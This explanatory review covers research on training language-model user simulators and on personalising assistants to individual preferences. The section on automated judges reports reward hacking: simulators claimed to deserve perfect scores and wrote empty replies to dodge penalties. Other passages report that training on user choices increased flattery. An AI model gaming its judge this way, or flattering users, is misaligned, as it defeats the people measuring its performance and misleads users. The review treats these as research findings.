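Fine-tuning on recorded answers is harder to justify when the answer is a written message. Someone who dislikes a plan might write "bad idea" or "not a good start", but the usual training penalizes a model for predicting the second if the person wrote the first. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HUMANLM* that fine-tuned user simulators (models that produce what a user would say) copied people's tone well, but their replies were too long and frequently took the opposite position to the real person's.

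Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring what the model writes. The model produces several replies to the same message, and a judge, usually another language model, scores each one. Training then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If four replies score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.2, so training makes the last one more likely and the first two less likely. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

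A single score can also be hard to learn from. Suppose a real comment about a wildfire expresses sympathy for the victims and opposition to the government's policy. One simulated comment gets only the sympathy right and another only the opposition. They may receive the same score, which doesn't indicate what the model should change in either.

HumanLM therefore scores the parts separately. Wu and colleagues first had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a profile of each user from up to 20 of their earliest messages. Training Qwen3 8B then involved two kinds of exercise:

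- The model receives the profile and a new post, and describes one aspect of the user's likely reaction: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating. GPT-5 mini compares several such descriptions with the real reply and scores each from 0 to 1.
- The model reasons about these aspects together, decides which to emphasise and writes the reply. GPT-5 mini scores how well the reply's content matches the real one.

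Wu and colleagues split 216,000 messages from 26,000 users between training and testing. The messages included YouTube comments on the news, book reviews, Reddit advice, responses to political blogs, chats with AI assistants and work emails. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the models from 0 to 100. Qwen3 8B averaged 9.5 without further training, 6.5 when fine-tuned on real replies, and 10.4 in the best version trained only on overall scores. HumanLM averaged 13.2.

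The paper reports that HumanLM improved on the best alternative for each kind of message by an average of 16.3%, but the gains look much smaller in points. The score rose from 13.6 to 18.5 for book reviews, and only from 5.8 to 6.1 for chats with assistants. A perfect score is unrealistic, since people would not write the same message twice, but a simulator that scores 13 is missing most of what the judge looked for.

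Wu and colleagues also had 111 online workers answer questions about themselves, write a reply to a Reddit post and compare it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for untrained Qwen3 and 27.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Its average similarity was 6.5 out of 10. The paper says in one place that 55.9% found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, and in another that 68.6% did. Either figure is far more favourable than the automatic scores. People may have been satisfied when a reply took their side, while the automatic judge also penalised replies for leaving out or adding points.

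### Rewarding replies that pass for the person's own

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, argue that matching one recorded reply is the wrong goal, because the same person could have said many other things. They adapted the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. A judge sees the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the user's. A score of 4 means it can't tell, and higher scores favour the simulated reply. The reward is

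r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

where s is the judge's score. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same reward. Without this limit, the model had learned to write replies that looked more human to the judge than the real ones.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way on conversations from PRISM and discussions on Reddit. They compared it with a version trained to write replies similar to the real one, using a method adapted from HumanLM without its separate scores for stance, emotion and so on. They recruited 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs containing one real reply and one written by a model. The table shows how often people wrongly picked the model's reply.

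| Training | PRISM conversations (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real replies only | 49 | 41 |
| Then similarity reward | 50 | 52 |
| Then Turing reward | 57 | 50 |

A perfect simulator would score 50%, because its replies would be impossible to tell apart from real ones. On PRISM, fine-tuning alone came close to that. The model trained with the Turing reward scored 57%, which suggests that its replies fitted people's idea of how a user writes slightly better than the users' real replies did. On Reddit, the two rewards did about equally well.

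A simulator can also pass for a person without knowing what that person thinks. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator only a summary of the user, without the user's earlier messages, it was about as hard to detect, but its replies were less similar in content to the user's real replies.

Zhou and colleagues' OdysSim project combines several methods on a much larger scale. They started with a base model, Qwen3 8B, to avoid the habits of an assistant, and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. When a conversation had no information about the speakers, another model wrote a short description of them from the first 60% of the turns. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of 23 tests, including role-play, negotiation, false beliefs and HumanLM's six kinds of message. Finally, they took the model they had trained from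 the base and fine-tuned it on the specialists' best answers to combine their skills.

The resulting model, OSim, averaged 64.6 out of 100 over the 23 tests, just below GPT-5.5 (65.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.8) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). It had the best or joint best score on eight tests, more than any other model. It did well in conversation but worse than those models at reasoning about beliefs. On SocSci210 it scored 75.1, compared with 78.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

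The comparison favours OSim on tests scored by a language model, because Zhou and colleagues used the same judge in training and testing. Only OSim had been trained to score well with that judge. A test outside the training data is therefore more convincing. In it, OSim played customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, and its reactions to the assistant matched those of real people 93.2% of the time by the test's measure, compared with 93.5% between different groups of real people.

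Wu and colleagues had measured HumanLM's gains only against other small models. In these results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher without special training than the best of several earlier simulators, including HumanLM, on five of the six kinds of message.

### Training the description of the user

A simulator can also fail because the description it receives leaves out important information about the user. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) kept the simulators fixed and trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write better descriptions. Each description, or user representation, has one part on what the user wants from the conversation and another on how the user generally behaves.

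They trained it in a loop:

1. UserRepGen reads a real conversation between a user and an assistant and writes a description of the user.
2. Two simulators, based on different models, use the description to hold the conversation again with an assistant.
3. A judge compares the simulated user with the real one and explains in words what the description missed.
4. The description-writing model revises the description using these comments.
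5. Training makes UserRepGen more likely to write the improved description at once, from the conversation alone.

The trained model no longer needs the simulations or comments, and its descriptions are more concrete. For example, instead of calling a user "goal-oriented", it may write that the user adds requirements one at a time rather than giving them all at the start.

Mehri and colleagues used 700 conversations for the test. A different model, GPT-5.4 mini, served as simulator, assistant and judge. As judge, it rated from 1 to 10 how faithfully each simulated user behaved.

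| Source of the description | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained | 3.41 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, trained on scores alone | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.90 |
| UserRepGen-4B | 4.95 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained, revised ten times using comments | 6.10 |

Without training, GPT-5.5 wrote only slightly better descriptions than the 4-billion-parameter model, although it is far more capable. Feedback on what was missing helped much more than a score, which supports the reasoning behind HumanLM's separate scores. However, each description in the table came from the conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. A high score may partly reflect a good record of that conversation rather than an understanding of how the user would behave in another.

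### What automated judges reward

HumanLM, the Turing reward, OdysSim and UserRepGen depend on language models that judge how closely a simulated person resembles a real one. These judges' scores mean little on their own. Untrained Qwen3 8B scored about 20 out of 100 on HumanLM's Reddit messages in Wu and colleagues' test, but 37 in Zhou and colleagues', which used a different judge and different scoring rules. Rankings may be more dependable, since the order of the models stayed the same when Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro repeat the scoring for the political blogs.

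A model can also learn to exploit its judge. During Zhou and colleagues' training for social interaction, simulated people began saying their relationship deserved a perfect score in about 20% to 25% of cases, until the researchers added a detector and a penalty. On HumanLM's messages, the judge subtracted points for errors, so the model learned to write replies such as "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. The researchers then changed the scoring and rewarded replies of a realistic length. Both groups could correct these faults because the replies were plainly absurd, but subtler faults would be harder to notice.

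Checking with a different judge or with people, as Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but the checks don't always agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies trained with the Turing reward more human than those trained for similarity on both PRISM and Reddit, whereas in people's judgments the difference was significant only on PRISM. People were usually worse than Claude at spotting the real reply, so they may not be the better judges.

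Even if resemblance were judged perfectly, a high score would not show that a model knows the individual. Many people react similarly to a Reddit post, so a simulator could resemble most of them by giving the most common reaction, just as predicting the average answer to each question scores well on surveys. In Wu and colleagues' test, 45% of participants found the best rival model's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. To find out how much of the resemblance depends on the person's description, researchers would have to give the simulator someone else's description and see how far the score fell.

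Mehri and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 147 people who had each held at least two conversations. The simulator always received the real user's task, with or without a description of someone's behaviour. Adding a stranger's description made the simulated user much more faithful, probably because it stopped the simulator from behaving like an assistant. A description of the right person, taken from their other conversation, brought only a modest further gain, so most of the benefit across conversations came from acting like a user in general.

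The descriptions contained some personal information. GPT-5.4 mini had to pick which of four conversations came from the same user. It succeeded 44% of the time when it read the full conversations, 39% with the untrained model's descriptions and 51% with UserRepGen's, compared with 25% for guessing. Mehri and colleagues point out that the same ability could help someone link conversations that users meant to keep separate.

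## Training assistants on preferences that differ between people

To train an assistant to give people the replies they want, developers use people's choices between replies instead of their recorded messages. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers usually use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the assistant to write replies that score well. The standard reward model gives a reply the same score for every user, which is a problem when users want different things.

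### How a single score favours the majority

The standard model assumes that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

P = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two replies, and the logistic function σ turns their difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

For many questions, one score is enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this training, gives an example from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with 21 models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was and, as almost anyone would, preferred the reply that named Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that named Jacob Zuma. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) also says that a shared standard works well for factual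 questions, but that it may not suit the user on matters such as career advice.

Suppose that 60% of users always prefer short answers, 40% always prefer long ones, and everyone makes the same number of choices. Let d be the score of the short answer minus that of the long one. Training looks for the d that minimises the average penalty,

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d)

The penalty is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At this stage, the reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people will choose the short answer.

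The harm occurs in the next step, when developers train the assistant to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of an answer with reward r by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1 and an even split at the start, the odds of a short answer become e^(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives short answers to everyone about 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on the choices without a separate reward model, leads to the same result.

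A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. With β = 1, the assistant would give short answers 60% of the time, regardless of who was asking. As with survey predictions drawn at random in the right proportions, only 52% of answers would suit the user, compared with about 60% before. To do better, the assistant needs information about which kind of user it is talking to.

The pooled choices don't contain that information. As with survey answers, one choice per person isn't enough to tell a lasting preference from a whim, so every remedy needs several choices, or other information, from each person. Many of the best-known collections of ratings don't record which choices came from the same person.

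### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden variable z to the reward model. It is a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes one person's preferences different from another's. The probability becomes

P = σ(r(1, z) − r(2, z))

so the same reply can score high for one person and low for another. Nobody observes z directly. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the person's earlier choices and estimates which values of z are plausible.

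Poddar and colleagues train the encoder and the reward model together. The training objective favours values of z that help predict the person's other choices, and penalises the encoder for moving far from a default distribution shared by everyone. This penalty discourages the encoder from representing a person as unusual unless their choices suggest it.

In the example with short and long answers, suppose that people follow their real preference only 80% of the time. Before a new user has chosen anything, there is a 40% chance that they prefer long answers. If they then choose the long answer twice, the chance rises to 91%, because someone who prefers long answers would do this 64% of the time and someone who prefers short ones only 4% of the time.

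The method needs no demographic facts and no retraining for each new user. In the experiments with language models, the encoder took one to eight of a user's earlier choices as input. Poddar and colleagues invented the users by applying rules to existing scores for replies. One kind of user always chose the more helpful of two replies, and another always chose the more honest one. A standard reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of their choices correctly, and adding the hidden variable raised this to 74.8%. With four kinds of user, the hidden variable raised accuracy from 53.5% to 61.5%.

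These tests favored the method because Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all the invented users agreed, which left the standard model with little to learn. The invented users were also perfectly consistent. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the earlier choices to imitate human error, the hidden variable still helped. It didn't help when they reversed half, because the choices then carried no information about the user.

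Choices also don't determine how large anyone's scores should be. Scores of 100 and 50 predict the same choice as scores of 50 and 0, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Poddar and colleagues found that the scores could spread much more widely for some values of z than for others, which makes it harder to train one assistant for everyone. They replaced each score with the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person would prefer that option to the alternatives. This helped in simulated robot tasks, such as moving an object to the place a user prefers.

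### Mixing a few shared preferences

Another approach assumes that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to the same few things. The reward model learns several shared scoring functions, and each person has a set of weights:

r(reply, person) = w1 × r1(reply) + w2 × r2(reply) + …

Suppose one function rewards brevity and scores a short answer 2 points above a long one, while another rewards detail and scores it 1 point below. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the short answer scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points higher overall, and they will choose it about 80% of the time. With the weights reversed, it scores 0.4 points lower, and they will choose it about 40% of the time. The shared functions are learned from all the users' data, and each person's own choices have to determine only a few weights.

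Needing little data from each person matters because real people make few choices. *EXACT* (2026) reports an average of about 19.5 comparisons per person in PRISM, and only about 10 for some people. With 20 comparisons, an estimate of how often someone picks the shorter answer has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so a mild preference can't be distinguished from no preference.

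In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on the people it was meant for. Their method mixes shared vectors instead of shared scoring functions. Each person gets a weighted combination of the vectors, which the model reads before the prompt as if it were ten extra pieces of text. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the vectors, the weights and the assistant together on the PRISM choices. They trained partly with one generic vector for everyone, so that the assistant would also have a vector to use for strangers.

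Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, came back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. The second was the same model trained further on everyone's pooled choices, and the third had the personal vectors. The fourth had no further training but received a description of the participant in its prompt. Half of the participants got a 70B version of this fourth model.

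| Model | Chosen after the first reply (%) | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (points out of 100) | Extra that people would pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal vectors | 31.8 | +5.8 | $0.43 |
| Pooled choices | 28.5 | +4.3 | $0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and the personal vectors added only about 1.5 points to the ratings. This is much less than the example with short and long answers suggests. One reason may be that even a pooled model can adapt to the prompt. If people who ask technical questions tend to like technical answers, the model can learn this without knowing who is asking. The participants' preferences may also have been more alike than those in the example.

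Part of the gain came from longer replies, which the further training encouraged. An extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by about 1.6. The personal vectors still had a significant advantage over ordinary Llama after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. The descriptions did poorly in large part because their replies were shorter.

The further training also made the models slightly more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with either trait, though specific, concrete detail raised ratings more. Training on people's choices therefore strengthens whatever pleases them within a few minutes, and the experiment can't show whether the same things benefit them over months.

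### Summaries trained together with the reward model

A user representation can also be a few sentences of ordinary text. A model can write such a summary without special training, but it may pick out the wrong things. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which invented users prefer to read about either cats or dogs. A model without this training summarised one user as someone who likes short, factual information. That might be true, but it doesn't help predict which animal that user will prefer to read about.

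Their method, PLUS, defines a good summary as one that helps the reward model predict the person's choices. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The summariser stays fixed and writes summaries from people's past conversations. The reward model reads each summary with two replies and learns to predict which reply the person chose.
2. The reward model stays fixed. The summariser writes new summaries and earns the logarithm of the probability that the reward model then gives to the person's real choice.

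A summary receives a reward of −0.22 if it leads the reward model to give the right reply a probability of 0.8, and −0.69 if it leaves that probability at 0.5. Reinforcement learning therefore makes summaries like the first more common. In the test with pets, the trained summariser wrote that the user was interested in cats and not in dogs.

The table shows how often small reward models, built on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, predicted the right choice. The first three columns of results come from invented users. In the first, users preferred one of two qualities in a reply. In the second, they preferred some of four qualities. In the third, they liked birds or rabbits, but the model had trained only on cats and dogs. The last two columns come from real people in PRISM.

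| Information about the user | Two qualities (%) | Four qualities (%) | New animals (%) | Real people seen in training (%) | New real people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 58.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Hidden variable | 58.4 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Examples of past conversations | 59.6 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summary | 59.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
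| PLUS summary | 69.4 | 62.1 | 93.7 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| True or self-stated preferences | 69.1 | 70.6 | 100 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS did far better than the alternatives for invented users. Training the two parts together was essential, as a larger reward model trained on summaries written by GPT-4o reached only 59.3% on the test with two qualities. The abstract reports a 25% improvement over the best other personalised reward model for new users and topics. The most favourable evidence for that claim comes from the test with new animals, where the invented users had clear and simple tastes.

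Real people were much harder to predict. PLUS was three points better than the standard model on new conversations with people it had trained on, but three points worse with people who were not in its training data. Nam and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The best result for new people, 65.3%, came from a method that estimates how much people disagree about a reply but makes the same prediction for everyone. Nam and colleagues blame the small dataset, which had only 1,000 people with varied tastes and few topics in common.

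The hidden variable also did much worse here than in Poddar and colleagues' tests with two qualities. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing a person's history into a fixed list of numbers loses too much information. Poddar and colleagues' results may also have been better because they took the earlier choices from a small fixed pool, so the encoder could learn what each choice revealed.

PLUS summaries can also go into the prompt of a stronger model. Nam and colleagues had GPT-4o answer new questions from 308 PRISM participants with and without their summaries, and the answers written with a summary won 72% of the comparisons. A reward model, rather than the participants, judged the answers. It was given the participants' survey ratings of what they value in an assistant, and such a model predicts new people's real choices only 62.3% of the time (last row of the table). The test also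 didn't include answers written with another person's summary, so some of the wins may come from advice that would improve answers for almost anyone, such as giving clear explanations.

Predictions of real choices are better evidence. For new people, the summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time without a summary and did no better with one. A model that is good at recognising generally better replies may therefore gain less from a short summary of the person, at least one written by a small model.

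### Training summaries on the replies themselves

PLUS uses choices to train a reward model, so the assistant benefits only indirectly. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model. A summariser writes a short description of the user's preferences, which scores higher if it makes the assistant more likely to give the reply the user preferred and less likely to give the one they rejected. Reinforcement learning trains the summariser to write descriptions that score higher. The developer can then also fine-tune the assistant to use the descriptions.

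A penalty keeps the summariser close to its original way of writing, so the descriptions stay readable. They also became shorter during training, although nothing rewarded brevity directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that text which doesn't help predict choices adds no reward and so tends to disappear. Across four benchmarks, the method generally improved personalisation and cut the text about the user by up to a factor of ten.

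Because the description is ordinary text, a developer can write it once and reuse it with other assistants, including commercial ones whose parameters are secret. Reusing it assumes that people's preferences stay much the same. PRISM-X offers some evidence that they do. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected what they wanted. Preferences that depend on mood or urgency would need something more flexible.

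### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when a written description replaces a person's ratings. The description, called a value profile, is a short statement of the values that might explain those ratings. For example, someone's ratings of offensive comments might suggest that they tolerate swearing but dislike stereotypes.

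The researchers divided each person's ratings into two parts. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the person's profile from the first part, and a second model, the decoder, predicted the ratings in the second part from the profile alone. They fine-tuned the decoder, Gemma 2 9B, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so the results apply to new people. They did not train Gemini further, partly to keep the profiles understandable.

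They compared four decoders. One knew nothing about the rater, one had demographic facts, one had the profile, and one had the original ratings from which Gemini had written the profile. Their measure of usable information is the fall in the average prediction penalty compared with the decoder that knew nothing:

information = penalty without the description − penalty with it

If the penalty is 0.90 with no information, 0.70 with the original ratings and 0.75 with the profile, then the ratings provide 0.20 of usable information and the profile provides 0.15. The profile therefore retains 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

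On the four largest datasets, more than 70% survived. One contains American opinions, another contains ratings of hateful comments, and a third contains ratings of toxic conversations with chatbots. The fourth contains moral judgements, but its "raters" are values, rights and duties rather than people. Results from two smaller datasets, including PRISM, were too noisy for firm conclusions.

Demographic facts generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was the dataset of American opinions, where demographics were more informative than the profiles because they included political affiliation. In the other four datasets with demographic facts, the profiles contained more usable information, and the two together usually worked best. This agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that age, gender, race and education are weak predictors of how a new person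 will rate a text.

The 70% figure compares the profile only with the ratings it is based on. If a dozen ratings reveal little about someone, so will a profile that keeps most of the information in them.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried a small set of shared profiles, chosen from 100 candidates, and gave each rater the one that best predicted their known ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information for toxicity ratings and 51% for American opinions. Eight did roughly as well as a separate profile for each person. On opinions, grouping raters by profile largely separated liberals from conservatives, although Gemini had not seen anyone's politics. On toxicity, it mainly separated tolerant raters from sensitive ones, and the groups cut across all the demographic categories. For hateful comments and moral judgements, a few profiles kept much less of the information.

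When a small number of types describes people well, an assistant can identify someone's type from only a few of their choices, and it stores less about them. This may also explain why a small set of shared preferences can be enough in one subject but not in another.

### Text and vectors compared

The evidence doesn't settle whether text or vectors are more accurate. With invented users, PLUS clearly beat the hidden variable. With real people, its advantage was 2.5 points for those it had trained on and 0.6 points for new ones. Both methods did worse than the standard model on new people. In PRISM-X, participants gave the personal vectors an average rating of 65, compared with 59 for written summaries of their preferences and 52 for demographic descriptions. But nobody had trained those summaries to be useful, or trained the model to use them, so the comparison was unfair to text. Neither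 study had people compare replies based on trained summaries with replies based on trained vectors.

Vectors take less computation to use. Those in PRISM-X took up the space of ten tokens, while the summary prompts averaged 581. But a vector works only with the model it was trained with, so a company that replaces its model has to learn everyone's vectors again.

Text is clearly better than a list of numbers when a user wants to know what the system has concluded about them, because nobody can tell from the numbers that they represent, say, a dislike of jargon. Some methods estimate each person's position on a fixed list of preferences. People can read these results too, but they can't include a preference that the list's designers left out.

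Being able to read a profile helps only if the model's predictions reflect what is in it. Sorensen and colleagues checked this by showing Gemini a question, two profiles and the two sets of predictions the decoder had made from them. Gemini had to match each set of predictions to its profile. For example, the decoder predicted that someone who puts the collective good first would call refusing a vaccine immoral, and that someone who believes strongly in individual liberty would call it moral. Gemini matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who edited a profile could therefore expect the predictions to change in a sensible direction.

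Both PLUS and value profiles would let users correct a mistake in this way, but neither study had users try it. People might not notice the errors. One PLUS summary describes a preference for a balance between detail and brevity, which few readers would dispute. Several values can also explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may pick one arbitrarily. A profile can predict ratings well and still misstate a person's reasons. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people might instead write their own profiles, for instance with the help of an interview, which would also let them decide what to reveal.

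### Invented users and real ones

The largest gains in this research come from tests on invented users, each of whom has one of a few known preferences and applies it consistently. These tests can show that a method can find such preferences, but not how often real people have them or how many choices it takes to discover them.

A language model that plays real people is not a full substitute either. Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics and what they had said about their values. The simulated participants' overall scores for the four models correlated with the real ones at 0.98 or more. But GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model only 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of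 the time.

GPT-4o also strongly favored whichever model came first. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, although the order was random. More recent simulators may do better. Still, a developer who used simulated people like these could learn that further training helps on average, but not whether the personalization suits the person it was meant for. In one of the two versions, the simulated people's ratings reversed the small advantage of personal vectors over pooled choices.

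*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that any claim to serve diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. The 72% win rate of PLUS is based on a reward model's estimate of preferences. PRISM-X used the participants' own preferences and found a small gain from fitting individuals.

### Personalisation within common rules

Even a perfect model of what someone prefers could be a bad guide for an assistant. Some people prefer replies that flatter them, confirm a false belief or demean others, and training on their choices would reinforce this. If assistants told people in each political camp what they liked to hear, people would have fewer facts in common to argue about. And a system that knows which arguments persuade a particular person could be used to manipulate them.

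Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, set out such risks and proposed a policy framework for limiting them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, defends a similar approach, distinguishing behaviour that mainly affects the user from behaviour that affects other people or factual accuracy. Under this proposal, an assistant may freely adapt its tone, length, format and level of difficulty, but factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of third parties must stay the same for everyone. In between are value-laden topics, sensitive subjects and vulnerable users, where an assistant may adapt only if users can see, correct and contest what it has learned about them.

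Gârbacea also argues that refusing to personalise has drawbacks, because a single standard imposes the majority's tastes on everyone else. The paper cites a study by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a good reason not to treat the single standard as neutral. But a detailed profile still makes it easier to target one person for manipulation than a shared default does, so on that point the case for personalisation depends on the safeguards working.

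Style is also hard to separate from substance. In an example from Nam and colleagues, a user asks GPT-4o whether Jesus Christ is the Son of God. The ordinary reply explains that Christians believe so. The personalised reply, based on a summary describing the user's preference for detailed, balanced answers without definitive statements, adds that Judaism and Islam disagree. A preference about style has changed what the user reads about religion. Both replies are accurate, so a rule that required only accuracy for every user would not stop an assistant from choosing different true facts for different people. Gârbacea therefore also wants assistants to expose users to a range of views, and points out that many people would rather not live in a bubble.

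Developers can build in common rules by adding a shared score to the personal one, but a strong personal preference can then outweigh a rule. For example, a false reply that loses 2 points for being false but gains 3 because the user likes it still wins. Developers can prevent this by first ruling out replies that break a common rule, then using the personal score to choose among the rest, though the assistant still has to recognise which replies break a rule.

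Some evidence suggests that a model's general training can keep such limits in place. *The Alignment Floor* (2026) tested prompts that tell a model to be enthusiastic. The rate of flattering or overly agreeable replies rose from 30% to 50% in a model with light safety training but did not change in a strongly trained one. But an instruction about tone is a much weaker pressure than training on a user's own choices, which PRISM-X found to increase flattery.

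Someone also has to decide what the common rules are. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and a right to contest the results, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree about values. A minority could still be outvoted, but only on a limited set of rules rather than on every feature of every reply.

Critics also object that nobody could audit an assistant that behaves differently for each of a billion users. Written profiles would make auditing easier. An auditor could ask the assistant the same medical question with thousands of different profiles and check whether the recommended dose stays the same while the wording changes.

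## Teaching an assistant about one person by asking and remembering

A profile describes what someone tends to want, but a particular request may depend on something the profile leaves out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy reading about tennis. That user might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. The assistant can find out by asking, whereas a longer list of the user's interests may not help, because much of what distinguishes people is person-by-item signal, which is specific to one person on one question.

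Suppose the two interests are equally likely. An assistant that guesses has a 50% chance of recommending the right article. If it first uses one turn to ask whether the user wants tournaments or technique, the chance rises to 100%. Asking how long the article should be would also take a turn, but the chance would stay at 50%.

Even a perfect question isn't always worth asking. If the assistant has even odds of guessing right and the user can correct a wrong guess in one turn, guessing adds half a turn on average and asking adds a whole one. At those odds, asking is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is more than twice as much trouble as a question, as it might be if the user wanted a three-month training plan. If the assistant is already 90% sure, a wrong answer has to be more than ten times as much trouble.

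### Interviews with real people

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions about which online articles to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some of the 388 participants yes-or-no questions and others open questions. It gave a third group examples it had made up, such as an article on yoga and mental health, and asked what they thought of each. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

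The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's real answers. GPT-4 generally did better with the interviews than with no information. The interviews also beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three areas, though the difference was not statistically significant in the one about the loaf of bread. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

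One reason may be that people don't know all their own rules until they see a specific case. A participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information.

### Whether models ask the right questions

The interviewer in that study started with a known set of decisions to predict. An ordinary assistant must also work out whether to ask questions and what to ask about. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It took problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science, medicine and social reasoning. It then used language models to invent 100 people with preferences about how answers were explained, such as how much jargon or reassurance to include. These preferences depended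 on the problem, since the same person may want technical terms when studying for an exam and plain language in an emergency. The simulated users answered whatever they were asked but volunteered nothing, and conversations lasted up to five turns.

A language model marked each reply out of 5 on every relevant preference, and the researchers weighted the marks by importance. If reassurance has a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, a reply with marks of 4 and 2 gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. They compared replies written with no information, after asking questions, and with the full list of preferences in the prompt:

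score = 100 × (after asking − no information) / (full list − no information)

A model scores 100 if asking helped as much as reading the list, and 0 if asking didn't help. A negative score means its replies suited the user less well than generic ones.

The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, or 29%. Each score is an average over many conversations, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt backfired. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged only 23 across the ten tests, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.

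Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Asking more was correlated (0.45) with replies that suited the user better, but forcing models to ask more helped only in social reasoning and hurt in mathematics and science. Trying to suit the user also led to mistakes. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking, so most of the loss came from adapting to preferences rather than from the extra turns.

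No real users took part, and the invented preferences may not be realistic. The automatic selection of preferences relevant to a problem matched the majority view of three human judges only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### A reward for curiosity

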